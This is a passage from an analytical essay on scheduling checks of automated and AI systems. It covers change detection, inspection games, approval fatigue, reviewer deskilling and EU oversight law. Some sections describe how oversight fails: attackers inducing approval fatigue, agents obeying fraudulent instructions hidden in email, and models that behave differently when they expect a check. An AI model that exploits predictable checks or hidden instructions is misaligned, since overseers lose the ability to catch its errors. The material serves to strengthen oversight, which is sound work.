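A cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, doesn't require an estimate of how often changes happen. Each day the reviewer adds the number of errors in her sample to a running total and subtracts one half. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. At a 1% error rate she expects 0.2 errors a day, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 6% she expects 1.2 errors a day, so the total climbs. The table compares this method with rules that use only the current day's sample.

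| When the reviewer investigates | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in a day's sample | 5.5 days | 1.4 days |
| Two errors in one day | 59 days | 2.9 days |
| Three errors in one day | 996 days | 8.7 days |
| Running total reaches 2 | 129 days | 3.5 days |
| Running total reaches 3.5 | 1,593 days | 5.6 days |

Within each kind of rule, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay in detecting a change. But a running-total threshold of 3.5 gives both fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than a threshold of three errors in one day, because it also uses evidence from previous days.

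The best rule depends on the costs. At the 6% rate, the system makes 25 extra errors a day, which cost $2,500. If a false alarm costs $500 and a change comes about once in 100 days, investigating after two errors in one day costs about $80 per day in false alarms and delays. Investigating at a running total of 2 costs $88, and investigating after any error costs about $125.

Pollock and Alden say that such costs are often hard or impossible to get. They instead plot the share of time a machine spends making scrap against the share spent on checks, and let the manager choose a point on the curve. They also object to averages like those in the table. The average time between false alarms, for example, describes a system that never changes, and few real systems are like that.

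### Driverless cars

Changes are hardest to notice when the failures that matter are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred test cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the cars' own death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

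Carrying passengers adds miles much faster than testing does. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025. By its own analysis, it had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Serious injuries are common enough to make this comparison possible, but deaths are much rarer. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about 1.4 deaths over that distance, which is too few for deaths alone to show much.

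The miles also come from many versions of the software, and a company that counts them all assumes that no update made the cars worse. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and has one death per 100 million miles, or about one a year. If an update tripled that rate, the average wait for the next death would be about 17 weeks. An operator who wants to notice sooner has to watch more frequent events, such as minor collisions and hard braking. This works only if the update affects these events the way it affects fatal crashes.

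### One operator, several robots

A supervisor with several systems to watch also has to divide her time among them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes supervising many AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Researchers met the same problem earlier with robots. They define a robot's neglect time as how long it can work alone before its performance drops too far. If each robot has a neglect time of nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can look after at most 1 + 9/1 = 10 robots. In practice she can manage fewer, because two robots may need her at once.

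The inspection formula gives an estimate of how often to check each robot. Suppose a warehouse robot gets stuck about once in 100 minutes, each minute stuck costs $1, and each check takes a minute of an operator's time, which costs 50 cents. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 0.5/0.01), or ten minutes, and one operator can check at most ten robots that often. If she has twenty, she can check each one only every 20 minutes, and the company loses about $2 a minute to stuck robots. A second operator would reduce that loss by $1 a minute and cost 50 cents a minute.

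If some robots fail more often than others, she should visit them more often, but less than proportionally. Suppose five of her ten robots get stuck four times as often as the rest. Under the square-root formula, she visits those five twice as often as the others, every 7.5 minutes instead of every 15.

| How often she visits the unreliable robots | Interval for unreliable robots | Interval for reliable robots | Loss per minute |
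|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the others | 10 min | 10 min | $1.25 |
| Twice as often | 7.5 min | 15 min | $1.13 |
| Four times as often | 6.25 min | 25 min | $1.25 |

Visiting the unreliable robots four times as often as the reliable ones is no better than visiting all ten equally often, because it leaves the reliable ones stuck for too long.

Robots that can call for help need fewer routine visits. Foster recommends clear rules for when an agent should pause and ask, based on whether the risk of an irreversible mistake outweighs the delay and distraction of an interruption. An operator who relies on these calls still has to check on the robot occasionally, since it may not detect that it is stuck.

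### Approval prompts and earned autonomy

Many AI agents that write code or use a web browser ask for permission before they act. The user checks a single output at each prompt, and can easily get too many prompts. A report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes approval fatigue, in which users who see prompt after prompt start to approve them without looking (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose.

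Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. Two of the actions would lose $5,000 each if wrong, and the others would lose $5 each. If the user has to approve all 200 and notices only 20% of the errors, the prompts prevent an average loss of about $22 a day. If the agent asks only about the two expensive actions and the user notices 80% of the errors, the prompts prevent an average loss of $80 a day. In this example, asking less often prevents more loss and also saves the user time.

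Singapore's guidelines for agents list four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. The inspection formula gives a rough idea of how fast. Suppose a check costs $50, an undetected failure costs $400 a day, and a supervisor treats a new agent as if she had already seen one failure in 25 days. Her estimated failure rate is 0.04 per day, and she checks every two and a half days. After 75 days without a failure, her estimate falls to 0.01 per day, and she checks every five days. To extend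 the interval to ten days, she needs a total of 375 days without a failure. Each doubling of the interval requires a record four times as long, counting the 25 days she assumed at the start.

She should also go back to checking more often after a failure. If the agent fails on day 75, her record is two failures in 100 days, and the interval between checks drops to about three and a half days. That calculation assumes the agent hasn't changed and is just less reliable than she had hoped. If the failure suggests that the agent has changed, the earlier record is less relevant, and she should return to two and a half days or start over.

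Anthropic data cited by Bengio and colleagues suggest that experienced users let an agent act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This fits a move from checking each action to watching for signs of trouble, though the data don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

Supervisors also have options besides full trust and full approval. One framework that Bengio and colleagues describe starts by slowing down the agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. A supervisor with such options can respond to weak evidence of a change, because a false alarm that only slows the agent does much less harm than one that stops it.

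### Events that should restart review

Regularly scheduled reviews cover changes that could come at any time. But some events give the supervisor a specific reason to think that the system, or her knowledge of it, has changed.

| Event | What may have changed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, instruction or tool | The error rate | Check a fresh random sample |
| Wider permissions | The loss from an error | Recalculate the break-even rate and the interval |
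| A new task or kind of input | Whether past checks represent current outputs | Keep a separate record for the new work |
| An alarm from the regular sample | The error rate | Investigate, and check more in the meantime |
| An incident or near miss, even at another company using the same system | The failure rate, or the kinds of failure to expect | Bring back approval for similar actions |
| Missing logs or a new reviewer | The detection probability | Treat the period as unchecked |

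An agent can also change without an update. Bengio and colleagues cite research from Shanghai AI Lab in which agents that learned from experience became less safe after particular incidents entered their memory. The cloud provider Tencent clears an agent's memory after every session, which keeps such changes from accumulating. Bengio and colleagues also favour separate monitoring agents, so that supervisors needn't rely on an agent's reports about itself.

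The reviewer can use the same odds calculation as before to decide how much to check after a change. Suppose the probability that the invoice system has moved to the 6% rate is 0.56%, and the vendor then releases an update. She thinks the update has a 10% chance of causing that move, which raises the probability to 10.5% before she checks any new entries. If she continues with 20 checks a day and finds no errors, the probability falls to 4% after the first day, 1.8% after the second and 1% after the third. If she instead makes 100 checks on the first day, at an extra cost of $240, and finds no errors, it falls below 0.1% that day.

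### Rare failures that can't be undone

The inspection formula assumes that a failure keeps causing losses until someone notices it, so an earlier check reduces the total loss. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the whole loss comes at once, and no later check can reduce it.

A supervisor also cannot learn from experience how often the system will fail in a way that would bankrupt the company. She can estimate the rate of common errors after seeing a few and adjust, but the first ruinous failure comes too late for that. Until then, her record contains no such failures, whether the risk is one in a thousand days or one in a million.

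Suppose an agent makes payments, and a bad one could lose $10 million. After 1,000 days without a failure, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per day, which still allows an expected loss of $30,000 a day. With a prior, she can estimate the loss instead of only bounding it, but the estimate depends mostly on the prior. If her prior is equivalent to having seen one failure in 25 days, she now expects to lose about $9,800 a day. A colleague whose prior is equivalent to one failure in 10,000 days expects to lose about $900 a day. After another year without a failure, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about eight.

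A long record of only small errors doesn't show that it's safe to stop reviewing an agent's outputs. An agent that rarely mistypes an amount may still follow a fraudulent instruction hidden in an email, and an attacker can keep trying until one works.

For actions like these, the supervisor can intervene before the loss occurs. Suppose the company holds every large payment for a day for review, which costs $500 a day, and the reviewer stops 80% of the disastrous ones. The hold pays for itself if the chance of a disastrous payment is above 0.00625% per day, or one in about 44 years. If the company relied on the agent's record alone to justify removing the hold, it would need 131 years without a disastrous payment to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower.

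Other safeguards don't depend on a reviewer. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them as a unit, which makes some otherwise irreversible failures reversible. Foster suggests enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a small, trusted mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $10,000 without a second signature. The company then has to verify that the mechanism works, which is much easier than predicting everything the agent might do.

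## Reasons to keep checking that information value leaves out

Most of the calculations so far assume that the system's error rate, though unknown to the reviewer, doesn't depend on whether she checks. But people often take more care when they know someone may check their work. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Someone without an umbrella can use the chance of rain to decide whether to go out because her decision doesn't change it, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who patrol more when more people speed.

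### A game between a company and its vendor

Suppose the vendor of the invoice system can process each entry properly or cut a corner, which saves the vendor $1 and makes the entry wrong. As before, a perfect check costs the company $3 and an escaped error costs it $100. If the company catches a cut corner, the vendor pays a $10 penalty, which the company doesn't keep, and ends up $9 worse off than if it had processed the entry properly.

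| | Vendor does the work properly | Vendor cuts a corner |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | Company −$3, vendor $0 | Company −$3, vendor −$9 |
| **Company doesn't check** | Company $0, vendor $0 | Company −$100, vendor +$1 |

If the company always checked, the vendor would do everything properly, and the company would then have no reason to check. If it stopped, the vendor would cut corners, and the company would start again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, is one in which both choose at random. Let p be the chance of a check and q the share of entries on which the vendor cuts a corner. The vendor is indifferent when

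(1 − p) · 1 = p · 9, which gives p = 10%,

and the company is indifferent when

100q = 3, which gives q = 3%.

The violation rate is the break-even error rate again.

If a heavier penalty raises the vendor's loss from $9 to $19, the company needs to check only 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, of entries to keep the vendor indifferent. The vendor still cuts corners on 3% of entries, because that rate depends only on the company's costs. Tsebelis proves the same for speeding drivers and the police. A heavier fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police then patrol less and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect. In the invoice game, lowering the cost of a check to $1 would reduce violations from 3% to 1%.

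*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the objections of Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, who argued that this result depends on both sides having only a few crude options and on the change in the penalty being small. If the penalty were 50 cents, for example, the vendor would profit from cutting a corner even when caught, so it would cut every corner. Raising the penalty to $10 would reduce violations from 100% to 3%, and further increases would have no effect. Franckx confirms that small changes in fines do not affect the violation rate, while large ones can alter which violations people choose between.

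The result also changes if the inspector keeps the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the transport association collects the fines. If the fare is f, the fine is b and each check costs e, the association checks a fraction f/b of passengers, and a fraction e/b of all passengers travel without a ticket. With a €2 fare, a €40 fine and a cost of €1 per check, these fractions are 5% and 2.5%, and doubling the fine would halve both.

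### Promising to check

Suppose the company can instead commit in advance to checking slightly more than 10% of entries, whatever the vendor does. The vendor then loses on average if it cuts corners, so it doesn't. The company pays about 30 cents per entry for checks and nothing for errors, compared with an expected $3 per entry in the original game. For 10,000 invoices, the total is about $3,000 instead of $30,000.

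| Vendor's loss if caught | Share of entries checked | Violations without commitment | Violations with commitment | Company's cost per entry without commitment | Company's cost per entry with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10% | 3% | None | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| $19 | 5% | 3% | None | $3.00 | $0.15 |
| $99 | 1% | 3% | None | $3.00 | $0.03 |

If the company commits to a checking strategy by announcing it first, a heavier penalty does help it, because fewer checks are then enough to deter the vendor. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector checks exactly as often with commitment as without it but does better, because the other side now complies. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, finds that this kind of commitment applies naturally to inspections.

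Each of the company's checks now finds a correct entry, as everyone expected. The checks lead to no corrections and provide no new information, so a reviewer following a value-of-information rule would stop. If the vendor foresaw this, it would go back to cutting corners. The company therefore needs a way to commit itself to checking, such as a contract with an outside auditor. It could also choose which entries to check in a public random draw, with odds that the vendor can verify. If its reviewer notices only 80% of cut corners, the company has to check 12.5% of entries to deter the vendor.

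Lenders have the same difficulty with borrowers' reports. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models people who know their own resources, which others can verify only by paying. Suppose a shop owes a lender $100 and has earned either $200 or $60. If it pays the $100, the lender doesn't need to see its books. If it claims to have earned only $60, the lender pays $5 to check and takes everything it finds. The shop then has no reason to lie, so each check confirms a report the lender already believed. Townsend offers costly verification as one explanation for why so many loans are simple debts.

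The lender can save money by verifying at random. A shop that earned $200 keeps $100 if it is honest. If it claims $60, it keeps $140 unless the lender verifies, in which case it keeps nothing. A 29% chance of verification is enough to keep the shop honest, as long as the lender carries out verifications it expects to be pointless.

Deterrence can also determine the size of a sample. Bushman and Kanodia (1996), in *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies*, study process control where the main purpose is to deter poor work, and show how to weigh the gain from a larger sample against its cost. To see how such a gain can arise, suppose a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong if she is careful and 6% if she isn't, and that being careful costs her $100 worth of effort. Her employer can't fine her but pays a bonus if a random sample of n entries contains no errors. To make care worthwhile for her, the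 employer has to pay an average bonus of

100/(1 − (0.94/0.99)ⁿ) dollars.

The bonus is $1,980 for a sample of one entry, $247 for ten and $108 for fifty, because a larger sample distinguishes careful from careless work more reliably. At $3 a check, and leaving aside the value of correcting errors, the combined cost of the bonus and the checks is lowest at about 24 entries. The employer expects the clerk to be careful at every sample size, so the whole gain from checking more entries comes from the smaller bonus.

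### Why the stopping point should be hard to predict

The reviewer with the Beta(1, 49) prior stops after at most 106 correct entries in a row. If she works from the top of the pile and the vendor knows her rule, it can process the first 106 entries properly and cut corners on the other 9,894. It gains $9,894, and the company loses nearly $990,000. She can prevent this by sampling at random from the finished pile. But if a clean sample leads her to stop checking later batches too, the vendor can cut corners on those without risk.

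Random timing isn't enough if the other side can tell when the checks have run out. Suppose the vendor can cut one corner a day for ten days, with the same gains and losses as before, and knows that the company will make exactly one check, which the vendor will notice. Von Stengel's formulas imply that the company should give each of the first nine days a 1/19 chance of being the day of the check and the last day a 10/19 chance. The vendor complies until it sees the check and then cuts a corner on every remaining day, 2.4 times on average. If the company instead checks each day independently with a probability slightly above 10%, it still makes about one check on average, but the vendor risks being caught every day and so complies throughout.

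Munich's ticket inspectors show what can happen when checks aren't fully random. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, and Avenhaus finds that Munich's figures roughly fit the formula for how often to check. He suggests that the shortfall may arise because habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before they can check anyone, or because the inspectors don't adjust enough for differences in when and how often people travel. Still, income from fines is a poor measure of deterrence, because if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

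Random checks needn't be equally likely for everyone. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when only some of them can be audited. The best scheme includes random audits targeted at certain claims. A predictable pause in checking can also be optimal. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, taxpayers start with a low income and may later move permanently to a high one. The tax authority leaves them alone at first and starts random audits only after they have reported a low income for long enough. Because a high income lasts, an audit after the pause can still catch someone who started hiding it during the pause. With invoices, the loss may already have happened by the time checking starts again.

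### Who can be deterred

Deterrence works only on people or firms with something to lose, such as a vendor's contract, a developer's reputation, or a worker's bonus or job. They don't need to understand game theory, since Tsebelis shows that the same equilibrium can arise when both sides move towards whatever has worked better for them. A penalty can't reduce mistakes that an honest vendor is unable to prevent, so it only makes the vendor's service more expensive.

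Checks also can't deter an AI system that produces the same output whether or not anyone checks it, though they may still deter its developer from skimping on testing. If the developer trains the system on the results of checks, it may make fewer of the errors that reviewers catch, but this is an effect of training, not deterrence. The game applies more directly to a system that behaves differently when it expects a check, as models that recognise tests may do. If checks are random and such a system can't foresee them, it can't tell when it could misbehave without being checked. But the 10% figure for the vendor comes from a gain of $1 and a loss of $9, and no contract specifies the corresponding numbers for an AI system, which may not treat correction or retraining as a loss at all.

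### Keeping the reviewer in practice

Suppose the company decides, correctly, that the invoice system needs no more checks. A year later an update breaks it, and the company asks the reviewer to check everything by hand. By then she may have lost some of her skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much skill an organisation must keep in reserve for such an interruption.

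They measure the ability to detect errors with an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct outputs flagged),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The second term is needed because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to d′² add up. One part is the ability of people without special training, which Gan and Gan set at 0.25 in their illustration, another is the reviewer's skill K, and the third is the evidence from an automated checker, if one is working. Each period she keeps a share of her skill, and practice and training add to it.

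Suppose the invoice reviewer flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct entries without automated help, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a skill K of 5.93. If she loses 10% of that skill each month without practice, and still flags 5% of correct entries, she will flag 58% of errors after six months and 40% after a year. If retraining also takes four months to have any effect, the company needs a reserve of skill from the start. To still flag 80% of errors in the last month before retraining helps, she must begin with 1/0.9³, or 1.37, times as much skill, which means flagging 89%. The 10% loss is an assumption, which Gan and Gan also use in their example, and a company would have to measure the real rate.

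Gan and Gan then ask how much skill an organisation would choose to keep if it bore the full cost of errors and foresaw the loss of skill. In their simulation, the answer depends on how good the organisation's automated checker is.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
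| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation drops all routine practice because human skill adds little while the checker works. This is reasonable by the organisation's own standard, since its expected total cost is lower than with a worse checker. But an attacker who could choose when to strike would wait until the checker failed. Requiring the organisation to detect at least half of the errors during any interruption would raise its cost by about 15% with the best checker and would not change it with the other two.

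These results come from a model, and its main effect may not hold if human skill and the automated checker make each other more useful. An observational study of colonoscopy that Gan and Gan cite offers suggestive evidence from real work. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Less skill could explain the drop, but so could less effort or a different mix of patients.

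Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, whereas Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people can detect unaided.

A company can keep its reviewers in practice without checking live outputs by planting known errors in entries that someone has already verified. These exercises may work better than live checks when the system is very accurate, because a reviewer who sees one real error in a thousand entries gets little practice at recognising errors. They also let the company measure how many errors she misses, which live checks alone can't.

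### When the law requires oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, notice and deal with anomalies, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can get credit, but an invoice system would normally not count as high-risk.

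These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

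Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. Oversight has to be in proportion to the risk, so a company can decide how many outputs to review. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should keep their skills when AI does the routine work. But a company must still appoint a competent overseer, even if it calculates that the overseer's checks would cost more than they save.

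Accountability can be a reason for review even where no such law applies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers fields such as patent examination and court filings, where people or organisations remain answerable for errors and can't pass the blame to an AI system. Review has substance only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs, L the time that a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time. If 10,000 decisions need six minutes each and the reviewers have 500 hours, they can properly review only half. Signing off all 10,000 would make them answerable for decisions they hadn't examined. Hiring more people may not help for long. By Naito's calculation, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, though the proposal rests on assumed growth rates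 and nobody has tested it.

### Putting a price on the other reasons

A defender of value-of-information rules can reply that they leave nothing out if the reviewer counts every benefit. The reviewer could assign a value to deterrence, practice and legal compliance, and add each to the value of a check.

This works for deterrence if she values the checking policy as a whole, but not if she adds a fixed sum to the value of each check. In the vendor game, a committed policy of checking 9% of entries doesn't deter the vendor, so the company loses about $91 per entry. Just above 10%, it loses 30 cents, and at 20% it loses 60 cents because the extra checks add no deterrence. Real vendors and workers differ in what they gain by cutting corners, so the change would usually be more gradual. The company would still need to estimate those gains and keep checking even after the vendor was deterred.

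The value of practice is easier to estimate in principle, because practice helps a reviewer correct more errors later. Suppose the invoice system might break down and get 6% of 10,000 entries wrong before anyone can repair it. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors would then save $24,000 more than one who notices 40%. If the chance of such a breakdown is 5% a year, it is worth spending up to $1,200 a year to keep the reviewer in practice, which covers 400 checks at $3 each. If the chance is 1%, only 80 checks a year are worthwhile. Few companies can use their own records to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance. Gan and Gan count this as an argument for requiring a minimum level of detection, since a company can set one without estimating how often its systems will fail.

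A legal duty is harder to treat this way. If a company multiplies the fine by the chance of getting caught and counts the result as a cost, it treats the duty as a fee for breaking the law. The calculation also omits the losses of the job applicant or borrower whom the duty protects, unless the company chooses to count them as its own. It makes more sense to rule out plans that break the law and then choose the best remaining plan. A bank that expects no financial gain from reviewing its credit decisions would still appoint and train an overseer, who could use the expected value of each check to decide which decisions to review first.

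## How human supervisors decide when to stop

The rules so far prescribe when a supervisor should check a system and when to stop. Since the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have studied what people do in practice, first with aircraft instruments, later with X-ray images and now with AI agents. People mostly adjust in the right direction, looking more often at things that change fast and more carefully at things that could do harm. But they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare or when they have already approved many outputs, whereas the formulas treat that share as fixed.

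### How often people look at instruments

The psychologist John Senders started from a theorem about signals. To reconstruct a signal whose fastest component has frequency W (its bandwidth), an observer has to sample it at least 2W times per second, so a slow pointer needs fewer looks than a fast one. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how he tested this. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. The number of looks per second at each dial was close to

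0.05 + 2.44W,

which is somewhat more than the theorem requires. In later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, and the relationship was much flatter, 0.18 + 0.61W. The table compares that line with the theorem.

| Bandwidth of the dial | Looks per minute under the theorem | Looks per minute on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| 0.12 Hz | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 0.20 Hz | 24.0 | 18.1 |
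| 0.48 Hz | 57.6 | 28.4 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary and at the fastest about half as often. They may have forgotten where the slow pointers were and had to look again. They may also have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the required rate, but that doesn't explain why the line was so much steeper with four dials. The students also adjusted less to the dials' speeds than the square-root formula for inspections would suggest. Under that formula, a system that fails 16 times as often gets four times as many checks, but the fastest dial, with 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest, got 2.4 times as many looks.

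But the theorem is a doubtful standard for judging these students, because it leaves out the time and effort a look takes and the loss from a missed crossing. An observer who only has to catch crossings can also ignore a pointer far from its limit. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, therefore proposed that the time until the next look depends on what the observer saw in the last one. They couldn't test this directly because the equipment of the 1960s couldn't record eyes and pointers together.

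Eisma and colleagues showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials and tracked their eye movements. The number of looks at each dial closely resembled that in the original experiments, and whether a participant looked at a dial depended on its pointer's current position and speed. A value-of-information rule works similarly, because the result of one check determines how soon the next is worthwhile. Part of the effect may be a reflex, because a fast pointer catches the eye. Convenience also mattered, as participants came closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at its edges.

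Every dial was equally important in all of these experiments, so they don't show whether people look more often where a miss would matter more. Paul Fitts had earlier recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and treated frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved most, and nobody had recorded the instruments' readings. Fleetwood later ran three experiments, with five people each, that varied the points for catching a crossing and added a delay before each look. Both changes affected how long people looked at each dial, so people do respond to the points and the delay, but experiments this small can't show how accurately.

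In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and William Rouse asked participants to predict a randomly varying signal and choose how long to wait before sampling it again, and penalized them for each sample. Participants tended to avoid long waits even when a long wait was best. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated what kind of signal would have made each participant's behaviour closest to optimal, and measured the participant's mistake by how much that signal differed from the real one. In the stock-ordering example, a supervisor who looks every two and a half days instead of every five behaves as if the squared error grew by 16 a day instead of 4.

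### When a supervisor is complacent

Researchers often call a supervisor complacent when she trusts an automated system and misses its failure. Around 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who can't watch everything at once will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule of checks. They would call her complacent only if she checks less often than that schedule requires, and too sceptical if she checks more often.

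Suppose again that the best interval between checks is five days. A supervisor who keeps to it will sometimes leave a failure unnoticed for almost that long. Investigators who find a four-day-old failure can't conclude that she was careless. A colleague who checks every ten days is complacent by this standard, even in a year without failures.

To apply the standard, an investigator has to know the failure rate, the cost of each check and the loss from a failure. Moray (1980) argued in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that nobody can explain how an operator responds without knowing how the operator values the possible outcomes. These values may differ from the employer's, so a worker may check on the schedule that best fits her own values and still look complacent to her employer.

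The standard also covers only how often a supervisor checks. She can check exactly on schedule and still miss a problem in what she is reviewing.

### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search simulated X-ray images of baggage. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

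Real searches often have even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Radiologists have missed as many as 30% of targets and baggage screeners as many as 95%, but these figures can't be attributed to rarity alone, because the images may also have been harder. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites better evidence from studies of the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and from others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare.

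One cause is that people stop sooner. When targets are rare, they take less time to decide that nothing is there, as Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*. This could be perfectly sensible. In Lijo's search model, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 0.8 as the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and the detection probability falls from 92% to 15%. A higher miss rate is therefore no more proof of a mistake than a missed failure is proof of complacency. (Lijo's AI reviewer also looked less when it was told that errors were rare.)

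But stopping sooner can't be the only cause, because people in a later study by Wolfe and colleagues still missed the rare targets when forced to respond more slowly. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect, in searches of changing displays, to how strongly an item has to stand out before a person responds to it. Some people also press the "absent" key too quickly out of habit. In the search model, rarity may both shorten the time a reviewer spends looking and lengthen the time she would need to find an error.

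### What repeated approvals do

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions has to find rare errors in a long series of similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this task using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour mattered.

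Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. About 17% refused it early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were bad. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness because a careful tester should have refused every one.

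Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own projects. The company doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 requests were the fastest clickers, some of the decline would come from differences between people rather than fatigue.

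### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each approval makes the next one less careful, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. She catches every dangerous action among the first C that she reviews. After that, her detection probability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. After ℓ reviews it is

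r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

If the guard sends the supervisor too few actions, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, she is tired by the time the dangerous ones arrive and approves them.

| Reviews before she tires (C) | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
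|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer in this table is simulated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people, and acknowledges that this assumption is why the best share falls below 100%. The risk scores are real outputs of a language model for 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled by hand. Three simulated reviewers, language models playing different roles, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

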